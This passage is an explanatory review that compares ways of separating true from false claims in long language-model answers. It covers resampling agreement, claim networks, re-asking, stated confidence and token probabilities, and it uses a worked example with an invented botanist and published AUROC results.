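# Which signals best separate true from false claims in long language model answers: the comparative evidence

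## What is compared: claims, truth labels, signals and scores

Large language models often answer questions about a person or a topic in several paragraphs, which tend to mix true statements with false ones. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations. Looking everything up catches many of them, but it is slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several search queries. Much research therefore looks for faster warning signs from the model itself, including the probabilities it gave to its own words, whether it repeats a statement when asked again, how confident it says it is, and patterns in its internal activations. This field is called uncertainty quantification.

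The comparisons assess one claim at a time because a long answer can mix true and false claims. In *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), paid annotators checked biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023. An average biography contained about 35 separate facts, and 58% of the facts were supported. Even sentences were too coarse a unit, since 40% of them contained both supported and unsupported facts.

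### One answer, five claims

Suppose someone asks a model for a biography of Marta Velling, a botanist invented for this example. The model writes: "Marta Velling was a Danish botanist. She studied in Copenhagen, described a new species of moss, and won a national science prize in 1970." A comparison of signals turns this answer into rows like these:

| Claim | Truth label | Fresh answers that support it |
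|---|---|---|
| Velling was a botanist | true | 9 of 10 |
| Velling was Danish | true | 8 of 10 |
| Velling studied in Copenhagen | false | 6 of 10 |
| Velling described a new species of moss | true | 4 of 10 |
| Velling won a national science prize in 1970 | false | 2 of 10 |

Each claim in the left column is one checkable statement extracted from a longer answer, now usually by a language model. Extraction seems to work well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) checked 410 extracted claims by hand. They found one that misreported the original answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text, and the extractor had missed three other claims.

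The middle column is the truth label, the verdict a grader gives each claim after comparing it with a reference. Suppose the encyclopedia article on Velling states that she studied in Aarhus and doesn't mention a prize. Both claims then count as false, although the article contradicts only one of them, because "false" in this literature usually means "not supported by the reference". Min and colleagues deliberately define a fact's status relative to a given source. They examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a system with a search engine attached, and attributed 23% of them to a conflict with the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true.

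Min and colleagues used human graders, at about $4 per biography. Most later work instead uses a language model that is given the reference text, and these models make grading mistakes. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to label claims as true, false or subjective, then discarded the subjective ones.

Obeso and colleagues label entities (names, dates, citations) in the original text rather than claims, because entities have clear boundaries and claims have to be reworded first. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) replace graders with exact matching. They set tasks with exactly one correct long answer, such as multiplying two matrices, and check each element. This eliminates labeling errors, but the tasks are very different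 from writing biographies.

### The four kinds of signal

The right column of the table shows a signal, which is any number computed from the model that is meant to be higher for true claims than for false ones. Four kinds dominate the literature.

**Token probability** combines probabilities that the model already produces as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The signal combines the probabilities of the tokens that express a claim. If the three tokens carrying the prize claim had probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, their product would be 0.17. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) defines the basic claim-level version this way. Longer claims tend to have lower products whether or not they are true,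 so a common alternative is the geometric mean, here 0.55. Perplexity is the inverse of that mean, so high perplexity points to a false claim.

**Resampling agreement** is the share of fresh answers to the same prompt that support a claim. The model answers the prompt again, say ten times, with enough randomness in word choice for the answers to differ. A language model then checks each fresh answer against each claim. In Jiang and colleagues' formula, a fresh answer counts as support only if it entails the claim, so an answer that leaves out the moss counts against the moss claim as much as one that denies it. A true but minor detail can therefore score 0.4. Semantic entropy, a related signal, groups resampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

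**Stated confidence** is the degree of certainty that a model writes out when asked. Jiang and colleagues distinguish asking in-line, while the model is extracting the claims, from asking post hoc, once the list of claims is complete. A related signal, P(True), is the token probability that the model gives to the answer "True" when asked whether a claim is true. It differs from the token probabilities of the claim's own words.

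**Probes** are small classifiers trained on a model's hidden activations, the lists of numbers the model computes while producing each token. Obeso and colleagues' simplest probe computes p = σ(w·h + b) for every token. Here h is the activation vector at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, w and b are weights learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entity gets the highest p among its tokens. Because p is the estimated probability of a hallucination, it must be reversed, for example by taking 1 − p, to fit the definition of a signal above.

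The four differ a lot in what they require:

| Signal | Access to the model | Labelled training data | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Token probabilities | No | Almost none |
| Resampling agreement | Text only | No | Several fresh answers, plus a check of every claim against each |
| Stated confidence | Text only | No | A few extra words, or a follow-up question |
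| P(True) | Token probabilities, or text only if one asks many times | No | A short query for each claim |
| Probe | Hidden activations | Yes | Almost none once the probe exists |

By Bouchard and colleagues' accounting, checking an answer with 25 claims for agreement with ten fresh answers requires 11 extra generations (one of them to extract the claims) and 250 comparisons between a claim and an answer. A probe requires work earlier, during training. Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on roughly 25,000 responses, and Claude 4 Sonnet labeled the long ones using web search.

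Limited access to a model can rule out a signal, however accurate it is. A user who reaches the model only through a company's interface cannot run a probe and may not get token probabilities either. Bouchard and colleagues could not get these probabilities even for Llama 4, whose weights are public, because the service they used did not return them.

### Scoring a signal

The standard score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher signal value than a random false one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

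In the Velling example the true claims have agreement scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the false claims have 0.6 and 0.2. Three true claims and two false ones make six pairs. The claims at 0.9 and 0.8 each beat both false claims, which is four pairs in the right order. The claim at 0.4 beats the one at 0.2 but loses to the one at 0.6. So five of six pairs are in order, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. (With more than one answer, researchers must also decide whether to compare claims across answers or only within the same one.)

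The AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well the scores separate out one class. If the aim is to find false claims, claims are flagged from the lowest score upward. The claim at 0.2 is false, so precision (the share of flagged claims that are false) is 1. The claim at 0.4 is true, so flagging it is a false alarm. The claim at 0.6 is false, which makes precision 2 out of 3. Averaging the precision at the two false claims gives 0.83, which matches the AUROC here only by coincidence. If the aim is instead to find true claims, flagged from the highest score downward, the same five scores give 0.92.

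The gap arises because the guessing level of an AUPRC equals the share of the class being detected, here 0.4 for false claims and 0.6 for true ones. Comparing AUPRC figures between papers can therefore mislead. Jiang and colleagues detect false claims, and on GPT-4's biographies agreement over ten answers has an AUPRC of 0.71, while a nearly useless signal has 0.39. That 0.71 is a much better result than the 0.78 that Bouchard and colleagues report for one of their weakest signals, with an AUROC of 0.58, on biographies from Gemini-2.5-Pro. They seem to be detecting true claims, and the 0.78 is high because 73% of the claims are true.

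A third score, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), measures how much accuracy rises as the least certain items are dropped. Of the five Velling claims, 60% are true. Dropping the lowest-scoring claim each time gives accuracies of 75%, 67%, 100% and 100%, and the average over all five stages, including the initial 60%, is 0.80. Dropping claims at random would give an average of 0.60, and an ideal signal, which drops both false claims first, would give 0.87. The PRR is the share of the possible gain that the signal achieves, which here is (0.80 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60), or about 0.75. Random dropping scores 0 on this scale, so a PRR of 0.5 is respectable, whereas an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Otherwise the choice between PRR and AUROC matters little, at least on the tasks of Amit and colleagues, who found the two almost perfectly correlated.

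All three scores depend only on how a signal ranks the claims. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match actual rates of truth. If a calibrated signal gives 0.8 to a large group of claims, about 80% of them should be true. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups claims into bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's average score and its share of true claims, weighting bins by the number of claims they contain.

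A signal's calibration can change while its ranking of claims stays the same. Dividing all five Velling scores by ten gives 0.09, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But the average score is now about 0.06 in a set where 60% of the claims are true, and with all five claims in one bin the ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.54. Conversely, a signal that gives every claim exactly 0.6 is perfectly calibrated on this set but cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

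Something close to the first case happens in practice. One variant of resampling agreement builds a network that links claims to the fresh answers supporting them, and scores each claim by PageRank, a measure of how central it is. On biographies from Gemini-2.5-Flash, Bouchard and colleagues report a decent AUROC of 0.77 for this signal but a very poor ECE of 0.71. The ECE is so high because PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the network, so each claim gets a tiny score, even though 72% of the claims are true.

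Poor calibration doesn't count against PageRank when the task is ranking claims. Vashurin and colleagues describe isotonic regression, which learns from labelled examples how to convert raw scores into realistic ones while keeping the items in order. With some labelled data, this method can often fix bad calibration. No conversion that preserves the order can fix a bad ranking, so comparisons of signals rely mostly on ranking scores.

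### What the models have to write about

Three sets of prompts are used repeatedly. One is FActScore, which is also the name of Min and colleagues' scoring method. Each prompt is "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The set includes 183 people with human labels and another 500 for automatic grading, and the reference is English Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose people of varied nationality, profession and fame. The share of ChatGPT's facts that were supported fell from 80% to 16% as the people became less famous.

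LongFact, from Wei and colleagues (2024), has 2,280 prompts on a wide range of topics. LongFact-object, a commonly used part of it, covers 38 topics according to *FactAlign* (2024). Researchers add a line to each prompt asking for "as many specific details and examples as possible", including names, numbers and dates, which gives the model many chances to make mistakes. The original grader also differs from FActScore's. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a language model splits the answer into facts and checks them with Google searches instead of a fixed article. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes FActScore as covering lesser-known people and LongFact as covering popular topics. This slightly oversimplifies FActScore, which includes famous people too, but LongFact is the easier set in the paper's tests.

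*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA as a set of 14,000 short questions. They were built from 16 types of relation in the database Wikidata, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, and their subjects ranged from famous to obscure, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. Jiang and colleagues kept the subjects but replaced the questions with a request for a paragraph of facts about each one. To make grading easier, they also removed subjects whose Wikipedia page had fewer than 1,500 characters, which probably excluded many of the most obscure. Results on long-form PopQA and on the original short questions therefore come from different tasks.

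### Does one signal win?

Fan and colleagues computed token probabilities and resampling agreement for FActScore claims. Agreement separated true from false claims much better, with an average AUROC of 0.83 over six models. The best of their three measures based on the answer's own tokens averaged 0.65 over the five models for which they could compute it.

On LongFact, though, Obeso and colleagues found a different order. For Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity scored 0.76, semantic entropy 0.72 and a simple probe 0.85. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, perplexity and semantic entropy both scored 0.71. The different order could be due to the subject matter, to their scoring of entities instead of claims, or to their use of semantic entropy instead of a count of supportive answers.

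Which signal works better can depend on the model, even when everything else is the same. In the FActScore results of Jiang and colleagues, post-hoc stated confidence scores higher than P(True) on GPT-3.5, 0.75 to 0.61, but P(True) scores higher on GPT-4, 0.76 to 0.70.

Short-answer questions show the same instability. Vashurin and colleagues found that asking models for their confidence did worse than sampling on two sets of free-form questions, but better on the multiple-choice test MMLU. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies with conflicting results on whether stated confidence or token probabilities are the better guide. It also reports that which one looks better can depend on how one measures them, even when the answers are identical.

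The comparisons rarely include all four kinds of signal. Jiang and colleagues left out probes and the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, as did Bouchard and colleagues at the claim level. Fan and colleagues left out stated confidence and probes. Obeso and colleagues tested all four kinds, but on entities rather than claims.

One view is that some signal is better than the others at separating true claims from false ones, and that results conflict because of noisy labels, mismatched units and weak versions of the competing signals. If so, that signal should keep its lead when researchers change the model, the subject and the scoring method one at a time. The other view is that no signal is better in general, and the right choice depends on the model, the subject and the scoring method.

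## The case for agreement across resampled answers

If any signal is best in general, it is most likely agreement across resampled answers. Jiang and colleagues, Bouchard and colleagues, and Fan and colleagues each compared signals on claims from biographies, and in all three comparisons agreement outscored every other kind of signal tested. But the best version of agreement differed between comparisons.

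### Why invented details vary

Supporters of agreement argue that the randomness in a model's word choice tends to change false details more than true ones. If a model has learned where a botanist studied, it gives most of the probability to one city, and most resampled answers name that city. If it hasn't, it usually names a city anyway. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* points out that this is because training rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance. The model spreads its probability over several plausible cities, so resampled answers name different ones.

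In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations as statements that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D, even though its instructions are identical.

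Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that agreement can't detect a falsehood that appears in every sample, but they argue that arbitrary errors make up a large share of all errors. Their main evidence comes from one-sentence answers to questions, not from long answers. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, even though the test counted every wrong answer, including the consistent errors that the measure isn't meant to detect. P(True) averaged 0.70, even though its prompt included the sampled answers and some solved examples.

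In theory, too, agreement should beat token probability. A model that is sure of a fact can still phrase it in several ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". The probability is split among these phrasings, so the model can look unsure of a fact it knows. Comparing answers by meaning removes this problem. In the same tests on one-sentence answers, an entropy computed from token probabilities without grouping answers by meaning averaged only 0.69. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that agreement can also reveal uncertainty where probability-based measures are overconfident.

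### Counting the answers that support a claim

Manakul, Liusie and Gales applied the idea to long answers in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), where they scored whole sentences. Later researchers mostly score claims, and the simplest method is a count:

agreement(c) = (number of fresh answers that entail c) / m

Here c is the claim and m is the number of fresh answers. An answer entails a claim if anyone who accepts the answer must also accept the claim. If 7 of 10 fresh answers entail the claim, the claim scores 0.7.

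Researchers check for entailment in different ways. Jiang and colleagues show the model one answer and one claim and ask whether the answer supports the claim, yes or no. Bouchard and colleagues use a much smaller model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. This model gives each option a probability, and they average the entailment probabilities over the fresh answers, so a claim can get a score such as 0.68 and not just a multiple of a tenth.

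The third option, neither, covers answers that don't mention the matter. Bouchard and colleagues tried a version of the score that penalizes a claim when fresh answers contradict it but not when they omit it. On biographies, its AUROC was 0.06 to 0.09 lower than the entailment score's, depending on the model. This is probably because fresh answers seldom contradict an invented detail but often omit it, which makes omission evidence against a claim. If a model invents a science prize for Marta Velling, for example, its next biography of her will probably leave the prize out rather than deny that she won it.

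### Linking claims through the answers they share

A plain count treats all supporting answers as equally good evidence. Jiang and colleagues proposed a refinement. They build a network with one node for each answer and one for each claim, and draw a link wherever an answer entails a claim. The plain count is then the number of links a claim has. They also score each claim by its closeness centrality, which depends on the number of steps from the claim to everything else in the network:

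closeness(c) = (N − 1) / (sum of the distances from c to the other nodes)

N is the number of nodes. (For networks that fall into separate parts, they use a corrected formula.)

Suppose a model writes only three answers about Velling, which support four claims between them:

| Claim | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Agreement | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velling was a botanist | yes | yes | yes | 1.00 | 0.67 |
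| Velling was Danish | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Velling described a new species of moss | yes | no | no | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Velling won a national science prize in 1970 | no | no | yes | 0.33 | 0.35 |

This network has seven nodes. The moss claim is one step from answer 1, two steps from each of the other claims in that answer, three from each of the other answers, and four from the prize claim. These distances add up to 15, so the moss claim's closeness is 6/15, or 0.40. The prize claim's distances add up to 17, so its closeness is 6/17, or 0.35.

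Each of these two claims has only one supporting answer, so a plain count can't separate them. Closeness ranks the moss claim higher because the answer that contains it has more in common with the other answers. Jiang and colleagues found that in biographies written by GPT-3.5, false claims tended to lie farther from other claims than true ones did.

### Asking again about one claim

Fan and colleagues describe a weakness in comparing whole answers. A model writes each sentence to fit what it has already written, so if it gets a person's profession wrong, it may invent a career to match, and its resampled answers may be similar. Yet when asked about the profession alone, the same model can give varying answers. Some researchers therefore turn each claim into a question and put it to the model separately.

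Farquhar and colleagues developed a version of this for semantic entropy. They rejected the simpler idea of having the model rewrite each sentence several times, because the new sentences often covered different topics, such as family one time and profession the next. Instead, a language model splits the answer into factual claims and writes questions to which each claim could be the answer. The original model answers each question three times without seeing its earlier text. The researchers then group the three new answers and the original claim by meaning, and compute

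entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the four items in each group. They average the result over all the questions for a claim.

Suppose the claim is that Velling studied in Copenhagen, and the question is "Where did Velling study?" If all three new answers are "Copenhagen", they form one group with the original claim, and the entropy is 0. If two are "Aarhus" and one is "Copenhagen", the answers and the claim form two groups of two, and the entropy is 0.69. If the claim and the three answers all differ, the entropy is 1.39, the maximum. High entropy suggests that the claim is false.

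The grouping can separate answers that agree, because it puts two answers together only if each entails the other. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' short-answer examples, a model dated the launch of a British broadcaster's digital service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The procedure put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. Counting supporting answers is less vulnerable to this error because it needs entailment in only one direction. An answer with the full date supports the claim that the launch was in 1998, but an answer with only the year doesn't support a claim with the full date.

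Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on long answers, using GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true. The hand labelling is a strength, but 150 claims is a small sample, and the researchers didn't compare re-asking with a count of supporting answers.

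### The comparison on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3

Jiang and colleagues ran the best-known comparison between agreement across resampled answers and models' assessments of their own claims. They sampled 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from long-form PopQA. For each person or subject, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B each generated ten answers, one with randomness turned off and nine with it on. The researchers extracted claims from five of the ten answers and merged duplicates, which gave an average of more than 2,000 claims per setting. They also used each model to identify which of its own answers supported which claims.

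For post-hoc stated confidence, the model chose one of six phrases for each claim, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)". For P(True), the researchers asked ten times whether the claim was true and counted how often the model answered "True", because they wanted methods that need only text. The AUROC scores were:

| Signal | FActScore: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | PopQA: GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 |
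|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ten answers | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Closeness, ten answers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Stated confidence, post hoc | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Stated confidence, in-line | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Plain agreement beats every form of self-assessment in all six columns, usually by 0.10 or more. The smallest gap is 0.08, with P(True) on GPT-4's biographies. In-line stated confidence performs about as well as guessing.

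For GPT-4 on PopQA, however, P(True) has a slightly higher AUPRC for false claims than plain agreement (0.59 against 0.57), even though its AUROC is far lower. This suggests that the few claims GPT-4 scores lowest on P(True) are very often false, but that its scores for the rest do little to separate true claims from false ones. Closeness still does better than both, at 0.69.

The design probably makes agreement look somewhat more effective than it is. A user normally reads one answer, but this test pools claims from five, so it includes details that appeared in only one of them, which are easy to mark down for lack of agreement. This may help explain why later scores are lower.

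Jiang and colleagues tested a third set of prompts, Natural Questions. Agreement across ten answers scored 0.68 to 0.75, while post-hoc stated confidence scored 0.45 to 0.54, no better than guessing. They put less weight on these results because the automatic grader marked true claims as false more often on this set.

### The comparison on newer models

Bouchard and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model wrote one biography for each of 500 FActScore prompts, followed by ten fresh ones. The researchers scored only the claims from the original biography, which is closer to what a user needs. They tested several variants of re-asking, and the table gives the best for each model. The scores are again AUROC:

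| Signal | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (entailment) | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Closeness | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Re-asking, best variant | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Agreement scores 0.10–0.17 higher than stated confidence, a lead similar to the one it had on the older models. It also scores higher on a second set of prompts about science and geography, but its scores are lower there and its lead shrinks to 0.04–0.09.

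With an AUROC just under 0.8, agreement scores rank many false claims above true ones, but they are still useful. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims with the lowest agreement scores, the share of true claims among the rest rose from 72% to about 90%.

Jiang and colleagues found that closeness in the claim network was clearly better than a plain count, but Bouchard and colleagues found that it gained at most 0.01 on biographies. Ties probably explain the difference. When the model gives yes-or-no verdicts on a handful of answers, many claims end up with the same count, and AUROC gives only half credit when a true and a false claim tie. Closeness breaks many of these ties. Bouchard and colleagues average probabilities instead, so their plain scores rarely tie and closeness has less to improve.

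Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Ties should be more common with five answers than with ten, and closeness did help more with five in all six combinations of model and prompt set. On GPT-4's biographies, for example, it added 0.03 with five answers and 0.02 with ten. The results on Natural Questions fit less well, because closeness hardly changed the AUROC there even though the verdicts were still yes or no. The poor labels on that set may have hidden a gain, or the network may help less on some material.

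Ties could also explain a smaller difference in how many fresh answers are worth collecting. Jiang and colleagues' plain count improved by 0.02 to 0.03 when they went from five answers to ten. Bouchard and colleagues' averaged probabilities improved by 0.05 to 0.07 between one fresh answer and three, but typically by less than 0.01 beyond five. Five answers are therefore probably enough for averaging probabilities, though ten are slightly better for counting yes-or-no verdicts.

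Neither study tested claim-level token probabilities or probes, so neither establishes that agreement is the best signal overall. Fan and colleagues partly fill the gap on token probabilities. In their test, agreement easily beat the token-based measures, with scores from 0.73 on GPT-4o to 0.90 on the open model Qwen2. Agreement also scored lowest on GPT-4o in Bouchard and colleagues' test, at 0.72.

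Fan and colleagues' results also show that the details of a sampling method matter a lot. Frequency scoring, another method based on sampled answers, averaged only 0.71. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.58, while the count of supporting answers scored 0.82. A weak result for one sampling method is therefore not strong evidence against agreement in general. This applies to semantic entropy, which Obeso and colleagues' probes beat.

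### What the methods cost

Bouchard and colleagues give formulas for the number of extra texts the language model must generate and the number of comparisons between texts. For an answer with 25 claims, the formulas give:

| Method | Extra generations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, five fresh answers | 6 | 125 |
| Agreement, ten fresh answers | 11 | 250 |
| Claim network, ten fresh answers | 31 | 750 |
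| Re-asking, one question per claim | 176 | 125 |

The network takes more work because it requires extracting the claims from every resampled answer and merging them into one list. In these experiments, that list was about three times as long as the list from the original answer. On one modest graphics card, the comparisons for a whole set of prompts took about 7.5 hours for the network and 2.5 hours for plain agreement, excluding text generation.

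Re-asking requires the most generations because each claim needs a question and six new answers. These generations are short, so 176 of them don't take sixteen times as much compute as 11 longer texts. But their number grows with every claim, whereas plain agreement needs the same number of fresh answers however many claims there are.

Given the computation required, Bouchard and colleagues recommend plain entailment with about five fresh answers as the default. This seems right for their version of the score. The network's extra computation is easier to justify with yes-or-no verdicts, where the network raised the AUROC by up to 0.06 with only five answers.

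### Does re-asking help?

The evidence on re-asking looks contradictory. In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, re-asking performed far worse than agreement. It did about as well as stated confidence on biographies and worse on science and geography. But Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* as the best way to apply existing methods to long answers.

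Bakman and colleagues started from 19 methods designed for short answers, including versions of all four kinds of signal. Each method takes a question and an answer and returns an uncertainty score. The researchers tried three ways of applying these methods to a claim:

- **Original prompt:** They used the original prompt as the question and the claim as the answer.
- **New question:** They had the model write a question for the claim, then used that question with the claim as the answer.
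- **New question and new answer:** They had the model answer the new question as well. If the new answer matched the claim in meaning, they scored the new answer. If it didn't, they gave the claim the worst possible score.

One study tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 50 FActScore prompts and 50 LongFact prompts, which yielded 1,049 to 1,780 claims per model and prompt set. By prediction rejection ratio (PRR), using the original prompt was the least effective, and writing both a new question and a new answer was generally the most effective. Averaging over five questions per claim nearly always beat using one.

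Much of the contradiction arises because the two studies compared re-asking with different methods. Bakman and colleagues compared it with other ways of adapting short-answer methods, including applying them to the original prompt, which is a very weak baseline. Semantic entropy scores a prompt rather than a particular answer, so when applied to the original prompt, it gives every claim in a biography the same score and can't separate true claims from false ones. None of their 19 methods counts how many fresh long answers support a claim, which is the method that beat re-asking in Bouchard and colleagues' study. Re-asking can therefore work better than using the original prompt and still work worse than measuring agreement.

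The two groups also did different things with the new answers. Bouchard and colleagues compared the new answers only with one another. Bakman and colleagues compared the new answer with the claim. The semantic entropy of Farquhar and colleagues falls in between, because it puts the claim into the same pool as the new answers. The difference shows up when the original answer says that Velling studied in Copenhagen and the model then answers the question three more times:

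| New answers | Agreement among new answers only | Semantic entropy, claim included | Comparison with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, Copenhagen, Copenhagen | 1 (looks true) | 0 (looks true) | match, so score the new answer |
| Aarhus, Aarhus, Aarhus | 1 (looks true) | 0.56 (doubtful) | no match, so worst score |
| Aarhus, Odense, Lund | 0 (looks false) | 1.39 (looks false) | no match, so worst score |

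The middle row is the important one because only the direct comparison handles it properly. The model consistently gives a different city when asked directly, which is strong evidence that it made a mistake in the biography. A score based only on agreement among the new answers rates the false claim as highly as a true one. Semantic entropy reflects the conflict, but it is lower for three contradictions than for an even split, which would give 0.69.

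Such conflicts are common for some models. Fan and colleagues had each model estimate how far its new answers contradicted the claims in its original biography. The estimates averaged 7% for GPT-4o and 32% for Mistral. These figures include cases where the new answers also contradict one another, so only some of the conflicts belong in the middle row.

Two other results suggest that comparing the new answers with the claim helps. Bakman and colleagues' approach of writing only a new question is close to what Bouchard and colleagues did when it is used with a method such as semantic entropy, because the score depends on how much the new answers vary and not on what the claim says. Adding the comparison with the claim generally improved the results. Fan and colleagues scored claims by the token probabilities of the new answers, without checking those answers against the claim. These scores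 averaged 0.71, compared with 0.83 for a count of supporting answers.

Bouchard and colleagues suggest another reason for their poor results, that small claims make bad questions. For example, the obvious question for checking the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor is what her profession was, but she has also worked as a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. New answers can differ and all be correct, which makes a true claim look doubtful. Asking whether she was an actor avoids this but gives the answer away. Re-asking about whole sentences, which can list all her professions, did beat re-asking about single claims in seven of their ten combinations of model and prompt set, even though sentences are usually harder to score.

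This problem is real, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two studies. Bakman and colleagues split their answers at least as finely, running the extraction step twice to make sure each claim contained a single fact. Comparing the new answer with the claim can make the problem worse, because a true claim gets the worst score if the model names another of Ryan's professions. Averaging over five questions should reduce this effect, but Bouchard and colleagues used only one question per claim. Their instructions also discouraged yes-or-no questions, while Bakman and colleagues' examples included one.

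Differences in grading probably matter less. Bakman and colleagues labelled claims using Google searches, and Bouchard and colleagues used Wikipedia articles, which leave out many true facts. These gaps lower the measured performance of any signal that rates the missing facts highly, so they can't easily explain why re-asking in particular did so badly.

The obvious next experiment is to run re-asking on Bouchard and colleagues' biographies with several questions per claim, comparing the answers with the original claim. These changes would have to raise re-asking's AUROC by about 0.1 or more to match plain agreement. Re-asking already takes the most computation of the three methods, and five questions per claim would take more. Until someone shows such a gain, counting the fresh answers that support a claim is the better choice.

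## The case for token probabilities

Token probabilities need no labelled examples or extra answers, whereas measuring agreement means generating several extra answers for every answer a user reads. Token probabilities also belong to particular words, so a program can highlight just a doubtful date instead of the whole sentence.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* that a model's output already contains information about which of its statements are false, so catching errors shouldn't have to depend on an outside source. Token scores also take little time to compute. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) report in *MUCH* that generating their answers took about 46 minutes, while computing a simple token score for all of them took eight seconds.

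The weakness of token probabilities is that they reflect all of the model's uncertainty about the next token, much of which is unrelated to whether the claim is true.

### From tokens to a score for a claim

Extracted claims are usually reworded, so researchers first have to find the words in the original answer that express each claim. Vashurin and colleagues have GPT-4 do this. For about 5% of claims, GPT-4 declines or returns words that aren't in the answer, and those claims are left out of the comparison. Dentan and colleagues avoid the problem by having a program split the answer itself, starting a new piece at punctuation marks and at common words such as "in" and "the". This method never loses a piece, but pieces such as "in Copenhagen" make sense only in context.

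The next step is to combine the tokens' probabilities into one number. Suppose that the prize claim in Marta Velling's biography rests on the words "won" (0.7), "prize" (0.8) and "1970" (0.3), and the moss claim on "described" (0.3), "species" (0.8) and "moss" (0.7). For simplicity, each word here is one token. The two words with a probability of 0.3 had these competitors:

| Position | Word written | Other words the model considered |
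|---|---|---|
| "She … *described* a new species" | described 0.30 | discovered 0.25, identified 0.20, taught 0.25 |
| "won a national science prize in *1970*" | 1970 0.30 | 1968 0.25, 1972 0.20, Stockholm 0.25 |

The common ways of combining the tokens give the two claims the same scores:

| Score | Calculation | Moss claim (true) | Prize claim (false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | log p₁ + … + log pₖ | −1.78 | −1.78 |
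| Mean log-probability | the sum divided by k | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| Minimum probability | the smallest p | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum entropy | the largest value of −Σ p(v) log p(v) at any position | 1.38 | 1.38 |

Here k is the number of tokens, and v runs over all the tokens the model could have written at a position. The sum of log-probabilities ranks claims in the same order as the product of the probabilities, and the mean ranks them in the same order as the geometric mean or perplexity. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability, regardless of which token it wrote.

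None of these scores can separate the two claims, although the model's uncertainty is very different in each. For the prize, the uncertainty was about the year, while for the moss it was mostly about which of several verbs with nearly the same meaning to use.

Summing a claim's token log-probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, usually works better than averaging them, even though a sum penalizes long claims. Dentan and colleagues tried four ways of combining token scores and got the best results from the product. In Vashurin and colleagues' test on biographies, the product had a higher AUROC than perplexity, which is based on the mean, in four of five settings.

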